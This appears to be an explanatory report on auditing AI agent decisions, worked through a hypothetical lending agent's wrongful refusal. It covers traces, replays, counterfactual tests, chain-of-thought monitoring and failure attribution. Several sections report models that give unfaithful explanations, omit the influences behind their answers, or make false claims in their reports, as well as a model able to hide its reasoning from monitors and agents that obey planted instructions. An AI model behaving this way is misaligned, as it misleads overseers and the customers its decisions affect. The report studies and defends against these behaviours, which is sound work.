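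Evidence can also support a claim without having influenced the agent. C-71's own credit report would support the claim that C-71 has never defaulted, even though the agent never fetched it. An auditor who looks only at what influenced the agent would miss the report.

People can disagree about how much evidence a claim needs to count as supported. Wang and colleagues say each project must set this threshold in advance, or different readers will draw different graphs from the same trace.

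### Linking claims to evidence with LEDGER

Drawing such a graph by hand would take far too long for most runs. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a program that builds a similar one automatically while a coding agent works. It has three layers:

1. **Trace records** are the messages, tool calls and results from the session. Ordinary code extracts them and keeps links to the original transcript.
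2. **Evidence nodes** group related records, such as a command with its output, or represent a file, table or plot.
3. **Workflow nodes** group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting data, making a change, checking it or stating a conclusion.

A model builds the upper two layers and adds six kinds of link. A requirement *frames* a step, a step *uses* or *produces* a file, a result *informs* later work, a change is *checked_by* a test, and evidence *supports* a claim. A reviewer can start with a sentence in the agent's final report and follow the links back to the commands and files behind it.

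Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions in Codex with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent cleaned hourly air-quality readings and described the daily pattern of each pollutant. Its first script failed because an optional piece of software was missing. LEDGER's graph linked that failure to the repairs and the successful rerun, and then to the tables and plot behind the agent's conclusions.

In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. After the function passed its first tests, the agent looked into how it should handle missing points, then added a fix and another test. The final message reported one passing test run, but the graph showed which behaviour each test had covered.

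These examples show that the idea can work, but not that it helps reviewers catch more errors. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how many links were correct or compare reviewers with and without the graph. They warn that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. For A-1042, the model might link the credit report to the refusal with *supports*, which would repeat the agent's own mistake. A reviewer should therefore open the original records before accepting a link.

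Better evidence supports a simpler tool. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an agent's report, the trace that preceded it, and instructions based on the kinds of false claim they had found. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, this detector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims and was right about 90.9% of the claims it flagged. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% and was right about 78.8% of those it flagged.

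The same researchers designed the detector and labelled the claims, which may make the result look better than it is. All the reports also came from coding agents. Even so, a lender could reasonably use a similar checker to choose which runs a person should read.

### How deployed agents use tools

Data on many kinds of agent comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's developer interface. Claude classified each one:

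- Nearly 50% were for software engineering. No other field accounted for more than a few percent.
- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the classifications, Claude had sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when none was involved, but its labels of no human involvement were nearly always right. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for very simple ones (87%). Anthropic looked at each call in isolation and couldn't link calls into complete runs, so a reader can't apply all five questions to this data.

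Complete sessions are available for coding agents. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 of them from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. This is the collection that Yang and colleagues used. It contains 1,996,558 tool calls:

| Type of call | Share |
|---|---|
| Shell commands, including version control | 46% |
| Editing or writing files | 16% |
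| Reading files | 15% |
| Searching files | 8% |
| Managing tasks and other agents | 6% |
| Tools on MCP servers | 1.4% |
| Asking the user a question | 0.4% |
| Web pages and web searches | 0.3% |
| Other | 7% |

A shell command can do almost anything, from listing files to deleting a database. For nearly half of these calls, then, a reader learns very little from the tool's name and has to read the arguments to see what the agent did. Agents also use shell commands heavily outside programming. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) reports on 153 sessions from a workshop for people who curate biological data, where 47% of the agents' 5,816 tool calls were shell commands.

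SWE-chat leaves out private company code, and about 16% of its sessions come from the firm that makes the logging software. It also omits some failures, because a session isn't saved if the programmer abandons the agent's work entirely.

Users leave many of the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each prompt set off around 10 actions on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who wants to know how the other 80% were made will often have to look in the trace.

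Agents are also getting more tools that change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that can modify something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Stein estimated usage from downloads and couldn't observe whether agents called the tools.

This evidence comes mostly from software work, so it is of little use for estimating how often an agent that decides loan applications would fetch the wrong person's file.

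### What a trace cannot show

A trace contains only the options that the model wrote down, which may not be all those that affected its choice. In A-1042 the model received both C-71 and C-77 and wrote nothing about the conflict. It may have overlooked C-71 or given the note more weight, and the trace would be the same in either case.

A trace also covers only the systems that somebody has set up to record. The lender can see that the credit bureau returned a report, but not whether the request left a mark on C-77's credit file that other lenders will see. Similarly, Anthropic's sample included agents that traded cryptocurrency, and Anthropic could see their orders but not whether anybody had executed them.

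A trace also can't establish why the agent preferred one tool to another. It shows which tools were available, which one the model chose and any explanation it wrote. Wang and colleagues treat such an explanation as the agent's own declaration, because a model can cite a document it didn't use or act on a note it never mentions. To find out whether the explanation is true, the lender has to change something in the input and run the decision again.

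## Testing the reasons an agent gives

When customer C-71 asks why the agent refused application A-1042, "why" can mean three different things:

| Meaning of "reason" | In A-1042 | How the lender can examine it |
|---|---|---|
| The text the model wrote | The applicant's credit report shows a default within the past year | Read the record |
| The input that changed the action | Probably the report for C-77, which the agent fetched because of the old note | Change the input and run the decision again |
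| The computation inside the model | Unknown | Inspect the model's internal activity, which most companies can't do |

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the model's answer. A faithful explanation can still be false. If the default in C-77's report led to the refusal, the model's explanation is faithful about the default, even though the default belongs to somebody else. The explanation is also incomplete, because it omits the note. The lender therefore has to check separately whether the explanation is true and whether it is faithful.

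### What vendors let customers read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is separate from the final message. A company that rents its model usually can't read the full text.

According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's developer documentation as of mid-2026, customers don't get the raw reasoning, and get a summary only if they request one. OpenAI also reports how many reasoning tokens the model produced, and can return an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the customer sends back with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off.

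According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text. Anthropic now tells developers that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought". Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* adds that Claude Mythos Preview omits even the summary unless the customer requests it.

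A company can avoid these limits by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends that software serving OpenAI's open-weight models return the raw reasoning by default.

Vendors have some good reasons to keep a model's raw reasoning secret. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Developers have shown raw reasoning to a few outsiders, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR, under agreed terms. A small lender is unlikely to get the same access.

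A summary may omit the real cause of a decision, either because the model never mentioned the old note in its reasoning or because the summary left it out. The lender should still request summaries but label them as such in its records. It should also save the encrypted copies, which it may need for a replay, and the token counts. A count of zero would show that there was no written reasoning to summarize.

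### Tests with planted hints

Researchers usually can't observe the real cause of a model's answer, so they introduce one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

The best-known version is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which used six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily a faithful one.

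Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind, for 41,832 runs in all. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of those runs. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its influenced runs, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

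Of the six types of hint, models were least likely to acknowledge those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, doing so 35.5% of the time. This type is also the closest to the lender's problem, because the agent itself had written the note about C-77 earlier.

The exact percentages are unreliable. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points, so a small difference between two models is weak evidence that the models differ.

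A keyword search also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognized. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, a customer who can read only the final answer is less likely to see an acknowledgment.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which researchers planted text inside the model's reasoning. For example, the planted text might include an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer, either because the model hated humans or because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The planted text affected the model's answers, but the model did not say so. A model's later account of a decision may therefore omit written reasoning that influenced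 it.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested models' stated reasons on deployment decisions rather than quiz questions. Researchers gave GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 cases in which the models could halt a deployment, then edited the facts and compared the effects with the reasons the models gave. Some edits substantially changed the decisions, but the models didn't mention them. The researchers caution that a changed number is easier to name than a change in the prose, so some kinds of omission may look worse than they are.

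They also found that 92 to 100% of the rationales from the first stage of the test fell under one label, expected value. A reason that fits nearly every case can't show which facts would change the decision. A lender would have the same difficulty with an agent that always cited "overall credit risk", so the lender should require the agent to name the particular fact and rule it relied on, so that the reason can be tested.

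### What newer models reveal

OpenAI tests its models by having a second model, the monitor, read the chain of thought and judge whether a planted change influenced the answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors generally did worse with Astra's reasoning than with that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty.

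The gap remained in two tests even when Astra wrote more. One test involved destructive actions, and the other involved a patient's opinion in a health question. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers in the patient-opinion test acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's, which helps customers who never see the reasoning.

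Astra is also much better than Sol or GPT-5.5 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tested this by telling the models to follow odd rules, such as avoiding certain words or alternating upper- and lower-case letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This shows that Astra could hide its reasons more easily, but not that it does so without being asked.

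Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can mislead, each of which needs a different test:

| Problem | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization after the fact | The model settles on an answer, then writes a plausible justification | Plant a cue and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Scaffolding | The model needs to write something to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter the reasoning and see whether performance falls as expected |
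| Hidden codes | Word choice or order contains information that a reader can't see | Reword the reasoning and see whether performance falls |

A check of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 found that none of the three companies had reported a full set of these tests. Customers can't run the tests themselves on a hosted model, because all three tests need the raw reasoning, which they can't see. Running the cue test on a summary isn't enough, since the summary may leave out a cue that appeared in the reasoning.

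### Why unfaithful text can still be useful

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for reading a model's chain of thought anyway. They don't claim that it describes everything the model computes. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

Their argument starts from the fact that most current models pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token they produce. A calculation with more steps than that has to continue through the text the model writes, which acts as its working memory. On a hard enough task, the model therefore has to write down something it uses. On easier tasks it may still write out reasoning, but only from habit.

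The stronger half of this argument doesn't apply to A-1042, because choosing between C-71 and C-77 takes almost no working memory. The model could pick the wrong one without writing anything about the choice. The lender therefore has to rely on the model's tendency to explain its choices, and Astra's shorter reasoning suggests that this tendency can weaken.

Reading agents' reasoning has still been useful. Korbak and colleagues cite agents that followed planted instructions and wrote things like "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Somebody should investigate any problem that appears in a chain of thought, but finding none is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

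*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has the best quantitative evidence in favour of explanations. It rests on the idea that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, read short descriptions of people or situations and gave a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, which is fairly close to a loan decision.

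Other models then tried to predict each model's answer for a second case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain would be 4 of the 20 possible percentage points, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decision-making that outsiders lack.

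However, 5 to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, which left four men to die instead of four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. On the income task, changes in education and occupation were more likely than other changes to produce a misleading explanation, but changes in sex, race or age were not. Most of the failures there looked like trouble describing complicated judgments rather than attempts to hide prejudice.

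It may be possible to train models to give more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training directly for readable, predictive reasoning improved those qualities in several settings, though it's not yet clear whether the gains last through further training.

The model's explanation is therefore a good source of hypotheses for the lender to test. For A-1042, the hypothesis is that the default in the credit report caused the refusal.

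### Replaying a decision

A replay on the same inputs shows how stable a decision is, and a replay with one input changed shows whether that input matters.

It's safer to replay A-1042 with the agent's tools frozen, so that the replay software returns the stored result of each call and blocks anything that would change an outside system. Restarting the agent with its tools connected as usual is the simplest method, but the credit bureau may return an updated report, the request may leave another mark on C-77's credit file, and the agent may record a second refusal.

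Frozen tools work only as long as the agent repeats its original calls. If the agent requests C-71's report during a replay, which it never fetched in the original run, there is no stored result to return. The software should then stop the replay and mark it as incomplete, because returning an empty result or an error could change the agent's decision.

The lender also needs the original model. If the vendor has retired that version, a replay on its successor shows what the successor would do, which may be quite different.

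### How often replays agree

The March 2026 version of *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports more than 4,700 runs of seven models on simulated financial tasks, such as deciding whether to escalate a suspicious transaction. Frontier models repeated their decisions in 50 to 96% of cases. Small models almost always repeated theirs, but were only 20 to 42% accurate.

The current version of Khatchadourian's study covers 2,957 runs. It drops the investment portfolio task, one of the original three, because that task's totals and labels were inconsistent. Hosted frontier models repeated their decisions in 64 to 94% of cases. The revision also drops the analysis of how repeatability relates to accuracy, so the figure of 20 to 42% deserves little weight. Even without that figure, repeatability doesn't show that decisions are accurate, because an agent that refused every applicant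 would be perfectly repeatable.

Even at the top of the current range, an auditor who replays 20 randomly chosen decisions will probably find at least one that doesn't match. If 94% of decisions repeat, the chance that all 20 do is 0.94²⁰, or about 29%. A failed replay is therefore weak evidence that somebody altered the record or that the agent has changed.

A matching decision doesn't show that the agent reached it in the same way, either. In July 2026, Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 simulated cases and measured the share of runs that matched the most common result for that case:

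| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools used, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, these scores can't fall below 33%, so the score in the last row is closer to the minimum than it looks. Some of the variation is trivial wording, but some affects the evidence. In one case, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs. Two runs found a record of 50 earlier cases, but the other used a slightly different search term and found no history. Sonnet made the same decision each time.

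Agreement also does not show that the records are complete. In a separate test on 48 runs of two small models, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record, and then deleted all the calls. Agreement between the repeats stayed at 100% because every record was missing the same thing.

The replay software can cause false agreement too. In some of Khatchadourian's older data, the software may have filled in a default decision when it couldn't read the model's answer. If a lender's software defaulted to "refuse", it could make the agent look more consistent than it is, so unreadable answers need a separate label.

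### A counterfactual test of A-1042

The lender wants to know whether the wrong credit report changed the decision on A-1042. It restores the run to the point just after step 2 and lets the agent continue 20 times with the original report for C-77. It then does the same with C-71's own report, which has no default. The instructions, application, note, model and settings stay the same.

In the second set, the lender also changes the reference in the recorded tool call from C-77 to C-71. Otherwise the call would request one person's report and the result would be about another person, which might affect the model's decision.

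The hidden reasoning from before step 2 may mention C-77, and the lender can't edit it because it is encrypted. If the vendor allows it, the lender can leave that reasoning out of both sets of replays. The comparison is then fair, though the replays are a little less like the original run.

Suppose the results are as follows:

| Report | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| C-77, as in the original run | 18 | 2 |
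| C-71, the applicant's own | 3 | 17 |

The refusal rate is 90% with the wrong report and 15% with the right one, a difference of 75 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.15 × 0.85/20) = 0.75 ± 0.20

or roughly 55 to 95 points. This formula is crude for samples as small as 20. Newcombe's method, which suits them better, gives about 46 to 87 points. With either range, the report clearly made a large difference.

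The test also gives evidence about the original run, though less directly. At the rates above, about 90 of 100 runs would end in refusal with the wrong report, and about 15 with the right one. So at most 15 of the 90 refusals would have happened anyway, and at least 75, or 83%, depended on the wrong report. The lender can tell C-71 that the wrong report very probably caused the refusal, but it can't be certain, because the original run could have been one of those 15. The estimate also assumes that the vendor's model still behaves as it did on the day of the original run, and the small samples make the 83% uncertain.

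The swap doesn't quite test the model's stated reason, because the two reports probably differ in more than the default. C-77 might also have higher debts or a shorter credit history. To test that reason, the lender should run a third set using C-77's report with only the default removed. If refusals fell to about 15%, that would support the explanation. If they stayed near 90%, something else in the report mattered and the explanation was unfaithful.

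These replays all start after the agent has fetched the report, so they don't test where C-77 came from. To test the note's influence, the lender would have to start a replay before that point, remove the note and see which customer's report the agent requested.

The exceptions are worth reading individually. In the two approvals with the wrong report, the agent may have noticed that the application named C-71, or it may have ignored the lending rule. The three refusals with the right report are more worrying. C-71 has no default, so the lender needs to know whether the agent found another valid ground for refusal or made one up.

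A full run takes about 14 seconds, so 40 replays would take less than ten minutes. That is fast enough for any disputed decision, but too slow to do for every application.

### Looking inside the model

Replay can show that the old note led the agent to request C-77, but not whether the model overlooked C-71 or gave the note more weight. To find out, somebody would have to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output.

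One method is a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from the model's activations. For the lender's agent, researchers could collect many runs with conflicting references and record the activations just before each credit-report call. They would train the probe to detect whether those activations represent the conflict. If the probe worked on new runs, it could warn the lender before the agent fetched the wrong report, even if the model wrote nothing about the conflict.

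A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Researchers use attribution methods to try to trace a choice, such as the "77" in the tool call, back to the parts of the input and internal activity that contributed to it. They can check the result by altering that activity and seeing whether the model calls the tool with a different reference. This is like the lender's replay test, except that the change happens inside the model.

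Ren and colleagues rank outside confirmation, such as a broker's records, as the strongest evidence, followed by inspection of the model, then replay, then internal logs and the agent's own account. This order makes sense as a ranking of how little the evidence depends on the agent's word, but methods for inspecting models are still immature. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reliable, practical tools for overseeing agents by inspecting their models would need further research breakthroughs. In September 2026 OpenAI was still investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading Astra's reasoning.

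The lender couldn't use these methods on a rented model, because the vendor returns only text and doesn't share the activations or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The lender could study an open-weight model on its own computers, but the findings might not apply to the model that made the decision. It can prevent a repeat without knowing whether the model overlooked C-71 or discounted it, by adding a few lines of ordinary code that compare the customer reference on the report with the one on the application before the agent can record a decision.

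## Investigating an incident

Repairing an agent too quickly can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Suppose customer C-71 complains 12 days after the lender refuses application A-1042. The lender's engineers could have the agent running again within the hour by deleting the old note about C-77 and adding a check on customer references. But if they copied nothing first, nobody could later show what the note said or find out which other applicants it had harmed.

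A safer order is to preserve the records, establish the timeline, trace the error back to its origin and then forward to every affected decision, confirm the cause by experiment, and write down what remains unknown. The lender can pause the agent at any point, and should do so at once if more wrong refusals seem likely.

### Preserve the records and configuration

The lender needs to save the agent's memory first because any new run can overwrite a note. It needs the history of the memory store as well as the current contents, which may already differ from what the agent read on the day of the incident.

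The lender should next collect the traces and the configuration from the day of the refusal: the versions of the model and harness, the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the permissions and the lending rules. It should also request any copies of the model calls that the vendor holds. If the vendor keeps them for 30 days, it will delete the copy of the refusal in 18 days and the copy of the document check that produced the note, which ran a week earlier, in 11.

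A snapshot can leave out state that affects what happens next, even if every copy restored from it behaves the same way. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that saved snapshots of a simulated tool environment at 24 points and continued from each one. A fixed script chose the actions instead of a model, but the tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of the same snapshot always behaved like each other. But they diverged from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once the snapshots included that position, every copy matched the original.

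The lender should therefore compare a restored copy with the original records rather than with another copy. For A-1042, it could rebuild the state before the second model call and check that the harness assembles exactly the text it originally sent. Comparing only the final decisions isn't enough, because in the snapshot experiment the final results were the same every time, even where the steps had diverged.

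### Fix the timeline from outside records

The investigator should build the timeline from systems that the agent doesn't control, then fit the agent's own records into it. Ren and colleagues give an invented example of why this matters, in which a trading agent's books show 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800. For A-1042, counting from the day the application came in, the timeline is:

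| Day | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clerk enters the application with reference C-77 | Application system's edit history |
| 1 | The agent checks for missing documents and saves C-77 in a note | Memory store's log |
| 2 | The clerk changes the reference to C-71 | Application system's edit history |
| 8, 10:42:05 | The lender requests the credit report for C-77 | Credit bureau's log |
| 8, 10:42:12 | The refusal enters the loan database | Loan database |
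| 20 | C-71 complains | Complaints system |

Clocks on different systems can disagree by a few seconds, which is enough to reverse the recorded order of two events. The investigator can correct for this by finding an event that both systems recorded. The request for C-77, for example, appears in both the agent's trace and the bureau's log.

According to this timeline, the clerk corrected the application six days before the refusal, so the agent was not working from an incorrect application when it decided.

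### Trace back to the origin

The investigator works back from the refusal, asking what each step depended on. The refusal depended on a default in a credit report. The report was for C-77 because the agent had requested that reference, which appeared only in the old note in the model's input. According to the memory store's log, the document check on day 1 wrote that note. The trace of that check shows that C-77 came from the application, as the clerk had first typed it.

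An investigator can easily stop too early. In Zhu and Pu's terms, the note is the origin, the request for C-77 is the activation and the refusal is a symptom. An investigator who stopped at the request would conclude that the model had picked a wrong number and might rewrite its instructions, leaving the note in place.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a planted fault in which later steps look more like the cause than the fault itself does. A payments agent works from an outdated instruction file that gives a limit of $50,000, although the current limit is $25,000. When a user asks it to pay an invoice for $45,000, it sends the invoice to the ordinary payments team instead of procurement. It also ignores a field that says procurement must review the invoice and another that says approval is still pending. Somebody who read only those two steps would probably blame the agent for ignoring warnings,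 but the fault began in the outdated file.

The investigator also has to decide how far back to trace the causes. The clerk's typing error came before the note, but clerks will always make some typing errors. The lender can do more about the other two causes: a correction to an application doesn't reach the agent's notes, and nothing compares the two references before a decision. The investigation report should name all three, because removing any one would have prevented the wrong refusal.

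### Trace forward to other decisions

A note that misled the agent once may have misled it in other runs. At 10,000 runs a day, the lender's agent made about 200,000 runs between the document check and the complaint, too many to read. If the harness records which notes it puts into each model call, the investigator can search for this note's identifier to find every run that received it. Searching the application field for A-1042 would miss runs on other applications.

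Suppose the search finds two more applications:

| Application | Why the harness retrieved the note | What the agent did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-1058, from customer C-84 | C-84 named C-71 as guarantor and cited A-1042 | Fetched C-77's report as the guarantor's | Refused, because of a default that C-71 doesn't have |
| A-1063, from customer C-77 | The note contains C-77 | Fetched C-77's report | Refused correctly, because C-77 had defaulted |

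C-84 has not complained and has little reason to, since it's normal for a lender to refuse a loan because of a guarantor's credit history. Without the forward search, the lender would probably never have found this second wrong refusal.

The agent received the note in both runs, but that doesn't show that the note affected both decisions. Wang and colleagues treat a path that content could have taken as only a candidate link until something confirms it. A-1063 looks unaffected because the agent fetched the right report. Still, the note might have misled the model into thinking C-77 had another application open, so the lender should rerun the A-1063 decision without the note before concluding that the note had no effect on it.

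The investigator also has to search for copies of the information. If the agent had finished A-1058 by saving a new note that the guarantor had a recent default, the investigator would need to search for that note as well, and keep searching until nothing new turned up. Effects can also spread outside the agent. The credit bureau may have marked C-77's file when the lender requested the report, and other software at the lender may have used the refusals.

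This depends on records of what the agent read from memory, which are easy to overlook. With only a log of writes, an investigator could tell when the note entered the store but not which runs received it. Ren and colleagues list three open questions for trading agents, and one is the general problem of finding every later decision that a corrupted input affected.

### Confirm the cause by intervention

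So far the note is only the most likely cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that showing an agent acted because of something in its history requires an experiment in which the investigator restores the agent to an earlier point, changes only that part of the history and lets the agent continue. Few researchers do this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used two models to classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model identified only one paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other identified three.

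They describe four kinds of change, which the lender could apply to A-1042 as follows:

| Change | Version for A-1042 | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the history | The note contains C-71 | Did the error in the note matter? |
| Substitute a placebo | An unrelated note of the same length | Did the note's content matter, or just its presence? |
| Swap the source | The same text, presented as a message from a clerk | Does the agent treat its own notes differently? |
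| Inject an error | A stale note added to a run that had none | Would this happen with other applications? |

The source of a statement can strongly affect whether a model corrects it. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false statement when it appeared as text from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning.

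The earlier test replayed the decision with a different credit report and showed that the wrong report mattered. Testing the note is quicker because each replay can stop as soon as the model requests a report. Suppose the agent requests C-77 in 13 of 20 replays with the original note, in none of 20 with the repaired note, and in none of 20 with the placebo. A true rate as high as 14% would still give zero out of 20 one time in twenty, but 14% is far below the 65% seen with the original note, so the lender can be confident that the content of the note led the agent to the wrong report.

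This works because nothing outside the agent had changed before the request. If the agent had already sent C-71 an email based on the note, repairing the note would leave the email in place, and the replay would test a situation that could never have occurred. The lender would have to restart the replay from before the email was sent.

### Record what remains unknown

The report on A-1042 should state what the lender could not establish:

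- why the model used C-77 when it had also received C-71
- whether the original run would have ended in refusal even with the right report, which the earlier replays put at no more than about one chance in six
- whether another lender saw a mark on C-77's credit file

The report should also mark which findings come directly from a record and which are inferred. Some reporting deadlines may fall before the lender has finished investigating. An early report should therefore label its conclusions as provisional, because people tend to repeat the first explanation they hear. An early report on A-1042 might well have blamed the clerk.

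### How well automated tools find the origin

Researchers call the search for the start of a failure "failure attribution", and many have tried to automate it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual measures. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a tool picks the exact step where the failure began. Agent accuracy is the share in which it picks the right agent from a team, even if it picks the wrong step. The lender has only one agent, so only step accuracy matters here.

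The best-known benchmark is Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best accuracy at the time was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the faulty step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Tools have since improved, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still reports much lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compares.

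*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. An open-weight model reads the trace of a failed run, and ReCast records that model's internal activity at each step. A small trained network then scores the steps, partly by how far this activity departs from the average for successful runs. Because the recorded activity comes from the model reading the trace, not from the agent that failed, a lender could use this method even if it rents its agent's model.

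The table compares ReCast's step accuracy with that of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that read each run one step at a time without special training:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | GPT-5.6 Luna | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed systems | 124 | 32.0% | 45.4% |
| Who&When, handcrafted systems | 58 | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 85 | 29.4% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 90 | 15.9% | 27.0% |
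| AFTraj-2K | 163 | 54.4% | 84.1% |
| Who&When Pro | 1,251 | 63.6% | 91.4% |

The first four rows contain failures that agents produced on their own. Who&When Pro contains errors that researchers planted, and AFTraj-2K mixes the two. ReCast also trained on other runs from each of the last two benchmarks, but did not do so for the first four rows. The lower scores are therefore a better guide to what to expect in a real investigation.

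### Why some scores mislead

Planted errors can be easy to find for reasons that have little to do with diagnosis. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words in each step, without letting it compare steps. The classifier found the faulty step in 95 to 100% of runs in the two parts of Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. In one of these parts, the reasoning stops after the planted error, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time.

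Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on those runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, scored 58.8%, and its score fell by only about 4 points. The audit didn't include ReCast, but similar clues may partly explain its 91.4% on the same benchmark.

Some low scores are also misleading because the labels used for scoring are unreliable. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 failures from Who&When and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

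Numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' rules raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6% to 24% on the handcrafted systems. A lender that asks a model to read its traces should number the steps.

Even experts disagree about where a failure began. When Chen and colleagues had experts label the runs in TraceElephant, their initial agreement on the step where the failure began was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Part of the difficulty is defining where a failure begins. Under their rules, if an agent makes a mistake that a later checker should have caught, the failure begins with the checker. If a lender added a human reviewer who missed the wrong reference, these rules would place the origin of the same refusal with the reviewer instead.

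### What helps the tools

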